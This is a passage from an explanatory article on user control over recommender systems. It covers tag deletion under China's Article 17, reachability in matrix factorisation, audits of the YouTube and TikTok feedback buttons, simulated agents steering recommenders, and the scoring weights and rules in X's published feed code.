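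An equal mixture of the fitted tag formula and matrix factorisation did as well on each measure as the better of the two methods. *Tag-Enhanced Collaborative Filtering for Increasing Transparency and Interactive Control* (2016) combines the two more closely by training one model on both tags and ratings. Users adjust tags, and the model converts the adjustments into changes in its unnamed factors. This also helps new users, who can pick a few tags before they have rated anything. However, one unnamed factor may stand for several qualities, so adjusting a tag may move films up or down the ranking because of qualities the tag doesn't describe.

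So in 2009, a recommender could use readable tags and still make good recommendations, as long as its formula included some learned parameters. Sen and colleagues' comparison covers only one film site and the methods of that time, so it can't show how tags would compare with the much larger models that rank feeds today.

### China's right to delete a tag

Chinese law requires services to let users choose or delete the tags used to target recommendations at their personal characteristics, and to let them switch off personalised recommendations. Both requirements are in Article 17 of the *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022, translated by DigiChina at Stanford University), in force since March 2022. Regulators can warn a company that breaks the rules and order it to comply. If it refuses or the case is serious, they can fine it between 10,000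 and 100,000 yuan and suspend its updates.

The August 2021 draft would have let users "select or modify" their tags, according to CGTN's *Chinese regulator moves to allow internet users to switch off algorithms* (2021). The final text drops the option to modify, so users have a right to delete "gambling" but no stated right to reduce its weight from 0.8 to 0.2. Deletion may be too large a change for someone who wants half as many gambling posts.

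Common apps quietly added an option to turn off personalised recommendations, which CSIS's *算法推荐终于可关闭,中国规定开世界先河*, a translated Chinese commentary, credits to Article 17. The availability of this option doesn't show how many people delete individual tags, or how much their feeds change when they do.

The effect will depend on how much the ranking relies on tags. The rules don't define a user tag, and they are easiest to apply where a service stores a readable label such as "interested in gambling". If the service also ranks posts with a learned model, that model may still use the person's past clicks on betting posts, because deleting the label wouldn't delete those clicks or any embedding the model has built from them.

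## Collaborative filtering and what ratings and buttons can change

In a tag-based recommender, a user can delete the tag "gambling" and see what they have deleted. Collaborative filtering needs no tags, so a user who wants fewer gambling films must use ratings, clicks and buttons instead. How much these can change the recommendations depends partly on the model's mathematics and partly on how the operator uses each signal.

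### How one rating changes many scores

Matrix factorisation predicts a rating with a sum called the *dot product* of the user's embedding and the film's. Training minimises the squared errors on past ratings, with a penalty on large numbers in the embeddings. Most versions also add fixed amounts to the prediction for films that everyone likes and users who rate generously. The examples below leave these amounts out and show ratings relative to the expected value, so +2 means two stars more than expected.

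When a person rates another film, the system can keep the film embeddings fixed and refit only that person's embedding, p. Dean, Rich and Recht (2019), in *Recommendations and User Agency*, analyse a common way of doing this, ridge regression:

p = (QᵀQ + λI)⁻¹ Qᵀr

Here r lists the person's ratings, and each row of Q is the embedding of a film they rated. I is the identity matrix, and λ is a positive number that controls the penalty on large values in p.

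Suppose a person has rated a poker drama with the embedding (1, 0) and a poker comedy with the embedding (1, 1). If λ is 1 and the two ratings are d and c, the formula gives

p = ((2d + c)/5, (2c − d)/5)

The person first gave both films +2, which made p equal to (1.2, 0.4). They no longer like poker, so they change the drama's rating to −2, which moves p to (−0.4, 1.2).

| Film | Embedding | Score before | Score after |
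|---|---|---|---|
| Poker drama | (1, 0) | 1.2 | −0.4 |
| Poker comedy | (1, 1) | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Office comedy | (0, 1) | 0.4 | 1.2 |

The office comedy's score has tripled, although the person has never rated it. This is a sensible guess, since someone who dislikes a poker drama but likes a poker comedy probably enjoys comedies. Still, it is a side effect of a request only about poker. An engineer with the film embeddings could calculate the change in advance, but the person can't, because they see only the star ratings.

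### Items that no rating can bring to the top

Dean and colleagues asked which items a person could get such a model to recommend by changing their ratings in any way the site allows. For a system that recommends only the highest-scoring item, the answer depends on where the item embeddings lie. If each embedding has two numbers, we can plot the items as points and stretch a rubber band around them. Only items at the corners of the band can score highest. With more numbers, the band becomes a surface called the *convex hull*.

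Take four items: A (1, 0), B (0, 1), D (−1, −1) and C (0.2, 0.2). C lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, and

C = 0.4A + 0.4B + 0.2D

The score is a dot product, so C's score for any user is 0.4 times A's score plus 0.4 times B's plus 0.2 times D's. The weights add up to 1, so C's score is a weighted average of the other three. It can't exceed the highest of them, so C can never rank first alone, whatever the user rates.

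| User embedding | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | −2 |
| (1, −0.5) | 1 | −0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 |
| (−1, −1) | −1 | −1 | −0.4 | 2 |

Some users might still like C. If its embedding were (0.6, 0.6), it would lie outside the triangle and come first for the user in the top row, with a score of 1.2. C is second for the user in the middle row, so a page with two recommendations would show it. If that user has seen A and the system leaves out films people have seen, C moves to first.

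Even when an item can rank first for somebody, a particular user may not be able to move their embedding far enough to make it rank first for them. If every item is a corner and ratings can take any value, a user can make any item rank first by controlling as many ratings as the embedding has numbers, provided the rated items are different enough from each other. A user may therefore need to control far more ratings in a model with 512 numbers per embedding than in one with 16. Real sites also limit ratings to a few stars, which restricts movement further.

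To see how much this matters with real data, Dean and colleagues trained models of several sizes on 10 million MovieLens ratings of 10,681 films. They counted a film as available if the model recommended it to an imaginary user with the same embedding as the film. A film that failed this test might still be recommended to a different user, so their counts of available films are minimums.

With 16 numbers per embedding, about 60% of the films passed for users who had seen fewer than 100 films. With 256 or 512 numbers, about 99% passed. The films that failed had fewer ratings and lower average ratings than the others, though some equally unpopular films passed.

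Whether a larger model gave users more control depended on which ratings they could change. Users who could edit a long rating history could reach more films with a large model. But when users could only rate five newly recommended films and couldn't change their old ratings, they could reach more with a smaller model. Rating five random films also gave them slightly more control than rating the five with the highest predicted ratings, since random films can let people express a taste the model hadn't already predicted.

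### Reachability when recommendations are partly random

Many recommenders choose partly at random and give items with higher scores a better chance. Curmei, Dean and Recht (2021), in *Quantifying Availability and Discovery in Recommender Systems via Stochastic Reachability*, extended the analysis to these systems. They consider a rule that recommends item i with probability

e^(βsᵢ) / (e^(βs₁) + e^(βs₂) + …)

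where s is an item's score and a larger β makes the choice less random. Instead of asking whether a user can reach an item, they calculate the highest probability of a recommendation that the user could achieve by changing their ratings.

In the example with four items, a user with no preferences has an embedding of (0, 0) and sees C 25% of the time. The best embedding for seeing C raises this to only about 26%, whatever the value of β. If ratings were unbounded, a user who wanted A could bring its probability as close to 100% as they liked. Randomness therefore gives C some exposure, but the user can do little to increase it.

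Curmei and colleagues also show that the model can be changed to make C reachable without altering any current prediction. The method adds a number to each embedding. A becomes (1, 0, 1), B becomes (0, 1, 1), D becomes (−1, −1, 0) and C becomes roughly (0.2, 0.2, 1.39). Every user starts with 0 in the new position, so all the scores stay the same. But for a user who can move to (0, 0, 1), C would score 1.39, compared with 1 for A and B. To move there, the user needs at least three suitable items to rate. The proof shows that accuracy doesn't require unreachable items, but it covers only the predictions made before the user's new ratings. The recommendations that follow might not be as good.

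The choice of model affects which items stay out of reach. Curmei and colleagues compared matrix factorisation with a *neighbourhood model*, which predicts a person's rating of a film from their ratings of similar films. On a set of one million MovieLens ratings, both models recommended films with high average ratings more often. They then calculated what would happen if each user rated the next ten recommendations in whatever way would best promote a chosen film. The correlation between a film's average rating and its chance of being recommended fell from 0.87 to 0.57 with matrix factorisation, but only from 0.95 to 0.94 with the neighbourhood model. So users could partly overcome matrix factorisation's bias towards well-liked films, but could do almost nothing about the neighbourhood model's.

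All these results describe the best a user could do with full knowledge of the embeddings. We can use them to identify when control is impossible, but even when a film is reachable, a real person may never find the ratings that would get it recommended.

### YouTube's buttons in 2022

Researchers have to test a working site from outside to find out how much ordinary people can change their recommendations. The largest such test of YouTube at the time was Mozilla's *Does this button work?* (Ricks and McCrosky, 2022). Volunteers installed a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube's videos. According to Mozilla's *Quantitative study*, the extension randomly assigned each volunteer to one of six groups. The group determined whether the button sent YouTube a dislike, a "Not interested" or a "Don't recommend channel", removed the video from the viewing history, or did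 nothing. In the sixth group, the button didn't appear.

The experiment ran from December 2021 to June 2022 and had 22,722 participants, of whom 6,147 rejected at least one video. Mozilla paired each rejected video with each later recommendation and counted the pair as a bad recommendation if the two videos were too similar. For example, if someone rejected a vaccine-sceptical video and was then recommended a cat video, a music video and another vaccine-sceptical video, Mozilla would count three pairs and one bad recommendation. Research assistants classified 44,434 pairs by hand, and a learned model classified the rest of the 163 million.

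The table gives the rates of bad recommendations that Tubefilter (2022) reported. It also gives Mozilla's figures for the share of bad recommendations that each button prevented, compared with the button that did nothing.

| What the button did | Bad recommendations | Share prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 39% | – |
| Not interested | 35% | 11% |
| Dislike | 35% | 12% |
| Remove from watch history | 28% | 29% |
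| Don't recommend channel | 22% | 43% |

The rates come from pairs that Mozilla considered high-risk, so they don't mean that 39% of a typical person's feed was unwanted. The comparison between groups is more informative, because people were randomly assigned their buttons.

MIT Technology Review (2022) observed that viewers use the two most effective buttons to give YouTube an order and the other two to express a sentiment. "Don't recommend channel" refers to a named attribute of the video, much as a rule or tag would. But videos from the rejected channel could still appear, and the button doesn't cover similar videos from other channels. One participant removed from their history a video about a grandmother who ate cookie dough for lunch every week. Over the next three months, YouTube recommended dozens more videos about people who had eaten or drunk something harmful, and eventually the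 grandmother video again.

A YouTube spokesperson told Gizmodo that the controls don't filter out whole topics or viewpoints, because this could create echo chambers. By that account, some of the recommendations Mozilla counted as bad were intended behaviour. Mozilla acknowledged that one press of a button perhaps shouldn't suppress a topic permanently, and that people might have kept watching similar videos afterwards. But someone who presses "Not interested" on a betting video can't tell whether YouTube will apply it to the video, the channel or the subject.

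### What later audits found

Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, got a very different result for the same button. They used *sock puppets*, automated accounts that behave like users. Each account watched 40 videos on one of four subjects, such as the political right or criticism of religion, and then repeatedly tried one method of removing recommendations for that subject. On the homepage, "Not interested" worked best, removing 88% of these recommendations on average. No method significantly reduced the recommendations shown beside a playing video.

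Liu and colleagues collected their data in August 2022, two months after Mozilla finished, so a change at YouTube probably doesn't explain the different results. The sock puppets repeatedly rejected one subject and did nothing else, while Mozilla's volunteers pressed the button when they felt like it and watched whatever they wanted in between. Mozilla also counted recommendations from the sidebar, where Liu and colleagues found little effect, as well as from the homepage. The button may therefore work well on the homepage for someone who uses it persistently, but poorly in ordinary use. Blocking channels one at a time may also be less effective against a subject that dozens of channels cover than against one channel's videos.

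TikTok relies more on behaviour that people don't think of as a request, such as how long they watch. In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested its mobile app with automated accounts interested in cooking, fitness or sports betting. They replayed one account's history on new accounts to create near-identical copies, then had the copies behave differently so that they could attribute differences between the feeds to that behaviour.

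Each original account searched for its topic, watched 25 of the results and then watched every video on that topic among 200 in its feed. For the next 200 videos, some copies of the account skipped everything, while others watched the videos on the topic and marked them "Not interested". Both methods made the topic appear less often, and the "Not interested" button usually worked better than skipping. But people can reach the button only by pressing and holding a video or opening the "Share" menu, where few would think to look for it.

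Some of the copies then began watching the topic again without pressing the button. Many of their feeds filled up with it again, though less often for sports betting than for cooking or fitness. That could be the right response for someone whose interest in cooking has returned, but someone trying to give up betting could undo their earlier request in a few weak moments. A rule that blocked betting videos would stay in force until the person removed it.

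These results may no longer describe either site. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) repeated an earlier audit after three years and found that the situation had changed significantly. Small changes in how the automated accounts behaved, such as slightly different topics of interest, could also alter the results.

### Simulated users who try to steer

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Steer the Black-Box?*, developed CtrlBench-Rec to measure how well users can steer a recommender without seeing inside it. The users are agents run by a language model, and each has a profile, a short history and a goal. Zhou and colleagues begin with 100 agents and repeatedly group similar ones and merge their profiles, until about 26 remain. The agents work on three tasks:

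- finding as many items as possible from a chosen category, such as war films
- moving the recommendations towards a chosen mix of interests
- getting the system to recommend obscure items instead of popular ones

Zhou and colleagues ran the agents on MovieLens films and Amazon toys, testing five recommenders. NARM and SASRec learn from the order in which people watch or buy things, while TwHIN-BERT and BGE represent text as embeddings. The fifth uses the language model Qwen3.5-4B to turn a person's history into search terms.

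After 20 rounds on MovieLens, the merged agents had found between 3.7% (with NARM) and 27.4% (with BGE) of the target films. A hundred agents choosing at random, about four times as many as the merged agents, found more with all five recommenders. The share found therefore reflects the number of agents as well as how well the system responds to each one.

Obscure items were especially hard to find. The agents found only 6.8% of the 44 film-noir titles, compared with 19.6% of the war films. But they found an even smaller share of the 471 romances, 6.4%, so rarity can't be the whole explanation. Zhou and colleagues suggest that romances vary too much for their embeddings to have a clear centre that an agent could aim at. In the popularity task, agents that looked for obscure films did only slightly better than random agents.

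The second task went better. Agents with a history of romances and thrillers tried to move towards action films, and after some initial resistance their profiles changed direction at around the ninth round. However, Zhou and colleagues measured this from the items the agents had interacted with, so part of the change came from the agents' own choices rather than the recommender.

When Zhou and colleagues extended the search to 200 rounds, the best agents levelled off at about 55% of the target items. The other 45% may still have been reachable. We know only that these agents failed, whereas in the example with items A to D the geometry rules out every possible rating. The agents could only "like" items, not reject them. People with a "Not interested" button might do better, or they might give up long before the 200th round.

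### "Because you watched" and its alternatives

Recommenders often add a reason such as "because you watched *Casino*". For some systems this reason is faithful. A neighbourhood model, for example, adds up a person's ratings of similar films, so an explanation can list the films that contributed most to the sum. But matrix factorisation mixes all the person's ratings into one embedding before scoring films. If a separate program then searches the person's history for the film most similar to the recommendation, its post hoc explanation can be wrong about why the film was recommended.

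Return to the poker drama (1, 0) and the poker comedy (1, 1), and suppose a person rated the drama +0.5 and the comedy +3. The system recommends a casino drama with the embedding (1, 0.2). The closest film in the person's history is the poker drama, so the label reads "because you watched the poker drama". We can check this by deleting one film at a time and refitting the person's embedding:

| History | Casino drama's score |
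|---|---|
| Both films | 1.02 |
| Without the poker drama | 1.20 |
| Without the poker comedy | 0.25 |

The label sounds plausible but is wrong, because the person's lukewarm rating of the poker drama lowered the casino drama's score. Deleting that rating would make another such recommendation more likely. If a film needs a score of 0.9 to appear, the accurate explanation is that the person wouldn't have seen the casino drama if they hadn't rated the poker comedy.

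This is a *counterfactual explanation*, a statement of what would have had to be different for the outcome to change. For example, a person can learn from it which past actions led to a betting video. Dean and colleagues connect it with reachability, which is the same kind of question about the future, such as whether any action would bring up something else.

A counterfactual explanation can name several actions together, as in "without these three clicks you would not see this". This is useful when each click alone makes little difference. The operator can verify the explanation by running the model again without those clicks, even if nobody understands the model's parameters. Finding the right clicks is harder, because a history of 50 clicks contains 19,600 different sets of three. A large system may need a shortcut that finds a good set without trying them all.

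The explanation also has to describe the history the model actually uses. If the operator removes the clicks from a person's visible history but keeps an old embedding built from them, the video may still appear. If the system picks partly at random, removing the clicks would at most have made the video less likely. Removing any one of several sets of clicks might also have changed the result, so the system has to choose which set to show. And a person who knows how to remove one betting video still won't know what will replace it or how to avoid the next one.

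There is less evidence on whether explanations help people control their recommendations. MovieLens users said that tag-based explanations helped them understand and choose films, but the study didn't test whether they could then change what the site recommended. People could use the help. In Liu and colleagues' survey of 300 American YouTube users, 44% didn't know about the "Not interested" button. Those who did thought it less effective than "Don't recommend channel", the opposite of the sock puppet results. Mozilla's participants also described working by trial and error. A counterfactual explanation could give users something specific to try, but these studies tested buttons, not explanations, so we can't tell from them whether people would use it or get the feed they wanted.

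## The X feed before and after its hand-made features were removed

X has published much of the code behind its main feed, For You, so outsiders can read part of the mechanism. Researchers who test YouTube and TikTok from outside can only infer what a button does from the videos that follow. X first published its code in March 2023, when the site was still Twitter, and did so again in 2026, after replacing most of the feed's machinery with one large learned model. Engineers had chosen thousands of facts for the older version's model to consider, but they left that choice to training in the newer one.

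### How the 2023 feed worked

Twitter received roughly 500 million new posts a day, according to a company statement quoted in *Twitter's Recommendation Algorithm*. It chose a few for each viewer in stages. Its code repository, *the algorithm*, contains several sources of candidate posts, two ranking models, a program that mixes the results, and filters for posts that shouldn't appear.

The first ranking model, the light ranker, was fast and crude. According to *Reference & Glossary*, a guide to the code, it was a logistic regression, which multiplies each input by one parameter, adds the results and turns the sum into a probability. It used about 20 inputs to cut millions of posts to a few thousand. The heavy ranker, a much larger learned model, then scored those posts using about 6,000 inputs.

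Many of these inputs were *hand-made features*, quantities that engineers chose to compute because they expected them to matter, such as how often the viewer had liked the author's posts or whether a post contained a link. Engineers could make the model ignore one of these features by removing it and retraining the model. The model's behaviour might not change, though, because a model without the count of past likes could learn almost as much from the count of past replies.

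The heavy ranker predicted 15 kinds of engagement, and Twitter combined these predictions using scoring weights, according to *Engagement Weight Calculator*, from the same guide. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists weights of 0.5 for a like, 1 for a retweet and 13.5 for a reply. The largest positive weight, 75, was for a reply that the post's author then engaged with.

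Nobody could have found these numbers by reading the code alone, because it contained zeros as placeholders and Twitter kept the actual values in settings that it could change without releasing new code. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton who analysed the release for the Knight First Amendment Institute, points out that Twitter had to publish the formula separately. Twitter also changed the published file soon afterwards. In *What Can We Learn from Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, an early analysis from CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, a reply was worth 27 retweets. In Landian News' list it was worth 13.5, so Twitter seems to have halved the figure.

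### One scoring weight and everyone's feed

Consider only likes and replies, and call the scoring weight of a reply w:

score = 0.5 × P(like) + w × P(reply)

P(like) is the predicted probability that this viewer will like the post. Suppose post A is a holiday photo with P(like) = 0.10 and P(reply) = 0.005. Post B is a provocative question with P(like) = 0.04 and P(reply) = 0.012.

| Reply weight (w) | Score of A | Score of B | Ranked first |
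|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | 0.185 | 0.344 | B |
| 13.5 | 0.118 | 0.182 | B |
| 5 | 0.075 | 0.080 | B |
| 4 | 0.070 | 0.068 | A |

The two posts tie when A's advantage in likes equals B's advantage in replies:

w = 0.5 × (0.10 − 0.04) / (0.012 − 0.005) ≈ 4.3

The question ranks above the photo only when w is greater than 4.3. An engineer with a log of predictions can do this calculation for every pair of posts before changing w. For example, cutting w from 13.5 to 5 would reverse the order of only those pairs where one post's lead in P(like) is between 10 and 27 times the other's lead in P(reply).

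Few adjustments to a learned system have effects this easy to predict, but the reply weight is the same for every viewer. If the operator lowers it to please people who are tired of arguments, people who enjoy debating will see fewer debates too. The ranking is personalized through the probabilities, which neither the viewer nor the engineer can set directly. The calculation also covers only the first feeds after the change, because people will then react to different posts and their reactions will become training data.

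The formula did give viewers one fairly strong means of control: negative feedback, such as "not interested", which had a scoring weight of −74. If a viewer's negative feedback raised the predicted chance of further negative feedback on a post from 0.1% to 0.3%, the post would lose 0.148 points, more than post A's whole score at w = 13.5. Narayanan concluded that people could improve their feeds by spending some time giving negative feedback, though he would have preferred more explicit controls.

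Twitter also multiplied the scores of posts from Twitter Blue's paying subscribers by between 2 and 4. If A's author subscribed, doubling would raise the photo's score from 0.118 to 0.235 and put it ahead of B. A post's reach doesn't necessarily grow in proportion to its score. Doubling the score of a post that already ranks first doesn't change its position, but doubling the score of a post just below a hundred close rivals could move it past all of them. Narayanan notes that only Twitter could have measured the effect on reach, by giving the boost to some users and not to others.

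Narayanan also objects more generally to treating the code as an explanation. The code specifies how to train the ranking models, but the models learned how to rank from records of what users did. Twitter withheld both the trained models and the records, citing safety and privacy. Without them, nobody outside Twitter could run the system to find out why it showed a certain post to a certain person. Narayanan adds that two models trained on the same data with different methods will generally behave more alike than two trained with the same method on different data. By that reasoning, the published code reveals less about how the system behaves than the withheld data would.

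### The 2026 feed, stage by stage

In October 2025 X's owner, Elon Musk, announced that the company aimed to delete all heuristics (hand-written rules of thumb) within four to six weeks, according to TechSpot's *X tests new way to keep users engaged when clicking links* (2025). He later said the feed had been "purely AI" since November, Social Media Today's *X Publishes AI-Powered Algorithm Code* reported. X published code for the new version in January 2026, followed by larger releases in May and August.

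The new feed still begins by collecting candidate posts. A component named Thunder holds recent posts in memory and supplies those from accounts the viewer follows. Another, Phoenix, finds posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow. It turns the viewer's history and each post into embeddings, then retrieves the posts whose embeddings have the highest dot products with the viewer's, much as matrix factorisation matches people with films. Changing the scoring weights cannot promote a post that neither component has retrieved.

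Phoenix then ranks the candidates with a *transformer*, the type of learned model behind most large language models. A transformer processes a sequence of items and learns which earlier items matter for each prediction. Here the items are the viewer's past engagements, the last 128 according to Social Media Today. X calls the model "Grok-based" because its engineers adapted the code of Grok-1, a language model from Musk's company xAI. For each post, the ranker outputs probabilities of actions rather than text, with 15 actions in the May version and about 60 in August.

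The 2023 formula, like the new system, used predictions about the individual viewer. Ruggero Lazzaroni, a researcher at the University of Graz, gives a different account in Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), saying that the old system calculated scores from the actual numbers of likes and replies, while the new one predicts them. The larger change is that the model now has to find useful patterns in the sequence of engagements, whereas engineers used to give it thousands of prepared quantities.

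X still uses scoring weights to combine the predictions. The table compares some of these weights in 2023 and 2026. The 2023 figures come from PostEverywhere, a company that sells social media software, and the 2026 figures come from *X published the real rules of reach* (2026).

| Predicted action | 2023 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 | 1 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 |
| Reply that the author engages with | 75 | Not listed |
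| Visit to the author's profile | 12, if a like or reply follows | 0 |
| Copying the post's link | Not listed | 20 |
| Viewing time | Not listed | 0.004 per second |
| "Not interested" | −74, for negative feedback in general | −43.2 |
| Report | −369 | −234 |

A smaller number in the right-hand column doesn't necessarily mean an action matters less, because a different model now supplies the probabilities. Comparing actions within a column is safer. A reply's scoring weight was 27 times that of a like in 2023 and is now 10 times that of a like.

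Even within a column, the numbers depend on both how much X values an action and how often people take it, according to a comment in the code. Reports are rare, so their predicted probabilities are tiny and need a large multiplier to have any effect. A 0.01% chance of a report lowers a post's score by 0.023 points, about as much as a 4.7% chance of a like raises it. The scoring weights apply to predictions, not counts, so JOPR rejects the claim that one report cancels 468 likes, which some users got by dividing 234 by 0.5. Actual reports may still affect a post through later training or other moderation systems.

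The system selects 50 posts by their final scores and, after some last checks, shows the viewer 35. It may reuse scores for up to three minutes, so someone who presses "not interested" on a betting post and refreshes at once may see a similar one, even if the model would now rank it lower.

A viewer's new engagements gradually replace the old ones in the model's input sequence. If 32 of someone's last 128 engagements were with betting posts, another 128 engagements with other subjects would remove all 32 from the sequence. The viewer's stored embedding could still preserve some of the interest in betting.

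### The rules that remain

X claims in its description of the May version that it has eliminated "every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". Whether this is true depends on what counts as a feature. X explains that it no longer designs features by hand to judge whether content is relevant, and the published ranker is consistent with that. Hello AI's *X just open sourced its algorithm* notes that the model now learns even how a post's age affects its ranking.

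Many hand-written rules still act before and after the ranker. The filters for muted words and blocked accounts remain, and another filter removes posts above a certain age, whatever the model has learned about age. A video must last at least ten seconds for a predicted "quality view" to add to its score.

The rule on *author diversity* lowers the scores of repeated posts by one author. With the settings published in August, a post that comes after k others by the same author keeps this share of its score:

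0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5ᵏ

One rule lowers the scores of successive posts from the same account. The first post keeps 100% of its score, the second 62.5%, the third 43.75%, and later posts at least 25%. Another rule multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow by 0.75, so the third post from such an account keeps about 33% of its score.

These rules can reverse the model's ranking. With the August reply weight of 5, post B beats post A by 0.080 to 0.075. If the viewer follows A's author but not B's, the 0.75 multiplier lowers B's score to 0.060 and A comes first. The model's predictions about the viewer are the same in both cases. An engineer could put B first again by raising the multiplier to 0.95, which would give B a score of 0.076.

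To help newcomers, the system can also lift one post with fewer than 1,000 views, from an author with fewer than 1,000 followers, to about the fifteenth place in the feed. A final step then lowers posts that are too similar to one another, with the balance between score and variety set to 0.65.

Some of these rules do a job that the ranker can't. X built the ranker so that candidate posts can't influence each other's scores, which lets X store and reuse the scores. As a result, the ranker can't account for a post being the fifth in a row by the same author. Posts have to be compared outside the ranker, and X chose to do this with a formula that people can read.

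The visibility filters are also rule-based. JOPR counts 26 checks that apply to posts from strangers but not to posts from accounts the viewer follows. X tunes some of its spam detectors to catch as much spam as possible, so they also catch harmless posts. X can accept these mistakes when it recommends posts from strangers, but not when they would hide posts from accounts the viewer has chosen to follow. As a result, a flagged post may reach only its author's followers.

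X's written claim is defensible for the inputs to its ranking model, and because X wrote "most heuristics", the claim allows for some to remain elsewhere. Musk's stronger descriptions don't match the code his company published. The feed of August 2026 is a learned model inside a set of rules, several of which can decide which of two posts comes first.

### Three changes and the levers behind them

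Nikita Bier, X's head of product, said in 2026 that the feed once had an explicit source for posts that a viewer's friends had liked, and that this had become implicit. With an explicit source, an engineer who wants more of these posts can have the source supply more candidates. Without it, friends' likes can affect the feed only if the models have learned to use them. X's change moved the decision about how much these likes count from code into the models' parameters, where nobody can adjust it separately.

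In July, X fixed a gap of this kind. Bier announced that data on mutual followers, people who follow each other, had been "missing from the algo". Engadget's *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow* (2026) quotes his complaint that the reply section had come to feel like a battleground among strangers. In the August code, the system adds 15 to the reply weight, raising it from 5 to 20, if the author and the viewer follow each other and the post is original. This is simpler than giving the model the missing data and letting it learn, which the announcement seemed to suggest.

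With this bonus, post A would score 0.05 + 20 × 0.005 = 0.15 if it came from a mutual follower, nearly twice B's 0.08. The bonus is larger for posts the viewer is more likely to reply to. It adds 0.30 to a friend's post with a 2% chance of a reply but only 0.015 to one with a 0.1% chance, so a close friend whose posts the viewer enjoys but never answers gains very little.

X's list of additions in May already included mutual-follow scores among the data that the feed fetches for each post, but perhaps nothing that set the ranking was using them. X had described the feed as free of hand-made features, yet it fixed a weakness in the feed by writing a rule about a relationship that engineers thought important. The rule needed one number and a few conditions, and X could state exactly how it affected the formula.

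The measured effects were small. According to Protos' *Crypto Twitter is back*, Bier reported 3.15% more replies, 1.8% more original posts and 1.19% more reach for small accounts. He also told an enthusiastic user that people were sending double the average number of posts and replies, which is hard to reconcile with those percentages. The test began on a Friday and the change went to everyone late the following Monday, so the test was too short to show whether the effect lasted.

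The third change, in October, was to the learned models themselves. Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* reported that Musk had announced two models, a ranking model that should predict viewing time more accurately and a retrieval model that looks for posts people will read to the end. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* notes that X hasn't disclosed how much influence the models have or whether every user's feed uses them.

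A better prediction of viewing time can reorder feeds even if every scoring weight stays the same. At 0.004 per second, a post with a predicted viewing time of 10 seconds gains 0.04. If a new model predicts 25 seconds, the same post gains 0.10, as much as it would from a 20% chance of a like. These figures assume that the predicted seconds are multiplied directly by 0.004, but the model may rescale its predictions first. Unlike the effect of the mutual-follow bonus, these gains can't be worked out from a formula, so X has to run the new model to see which posts gain.

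| Change | What X altered | Can engineers calculate the effect in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| Posts that friends liked | Code: an explicit source became implicit | No, learned models now decide |
| Mutual followers | Code: a conditional bonus to a scoring weight | Yes, for given predictions |
| Reading time | Parameters: new learned models | Only by running the models |

In 2023, Narayanan welcomed the fact that the feed apparently didn't predict passive behaviour, such as pausing over a post. He argued that ranking by such behaviour amplifies material that people can't help staring at, even if they would never choose to share it. The reading-time models predict the kind of behaviour he warned against using, though ranking posts by whether people are likely to finish them might also favour careful explanations. IBTimes UK observes that an angry argument can hold a reader's attention as well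 as a useful account can.

None of the listed scoring weights applies to what viewers say they value. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) and a 2026 *PNAS* study of 715 users both concern the gap between engagement and stated values. More accurate predictions wouldn't close this gap. Suppose someone wants calm discussion but reliably replies to insults. If the formula rewards replies, the feed will show that person more insults as the model gets better at predicting those replies. To correct this, X would have to change what the formula rewards or ask people what they want.

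### From code to an explanation

X's January release revealed less about the ranking formula than its 2023 release. X left out the scoring weights "for security reasons" and published neither the trained model nor its training data. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Engadget that the code was "redacted" and gave the false impression that someone could use it for an audit. Lazzaroni, who simulates social networks to test other ways of ranking, had the code but not the model it needs to run. Mohsen Foroughifar of Carnegie Mellon University was most concerned about the missing training data, because a model trained on biased data may be biased whatever its code looks like.

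Thickstun also thought that the new design made the feed harder for X's own engineers to understand, since more of the decisions now happen inside a learned model. Releasing code cannot fix that, because it can only give outsiders the understanding that the engineers already have.

In May, X added a small trained version of Phoenix with two transformer layers, along with a program that runs retrieval and ranking from start to finish. Researchers could feed in an invented history and see how the ranking changed, but they couldn't assume the much larger model in the live feed would respond the same way.

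The August release was 10 to 15 times larger than the previous one and included the scoring weights and many of the filters. In a TechCrunch interview excerpted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, Keith Coleman, X's vice-president of product, said that people outside the company could run some of the systems. *What's missing* (2026), an anonymous guide to the code, lists what X withheld: the live model's parameters, the code that builds a viewer's action history and the prompts for its content classifiers. X also replaced several cutoffs in the safety rules with the dummy value 9.99.

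Suppose a viewer asks why post B, which we can now imagine is a betting post from a stranger, appeared in their feed. With access to its own predictions, X could give this trace:

1. Phoenix retrieved the post, and it passed every filter.
2. The model predicted a 4% chance of a like and a 1.2% chance of a reply.
3. The like contributed 0.02 and the reply 0.06, for a total of 0.08.
4. The rule for strangers reduced the total to 0.06, which was high enough for a place in the feed.

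Every step in the trace is true, and an engineer can use it to answer some counterfactual questions. For example, predicted replies supplied three quarters of the score, so with a reply weight of 2 the post would have scored 0.033 instead of 0.06. A viewer would probably ask instead why X predicted that they might reply to a bookmaker, and the trace has only the number 0.012 for that.

X could look for a counterfactual explanation by deleting some past engagements, such as replies to poker posts, and running the model again. The ranker's design makes this test cleaner because other candidates can't affect the prediction. Outsiders would need the live model and a person's history to run the test on that person's real feed.

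X's "Under the Hood" page lets some users check their labels, but it doesn't explain why a viewer received a post. X began it as a pilot for randomly chosen accounts that were at least a year old and had posted at least ten times in the previous month.

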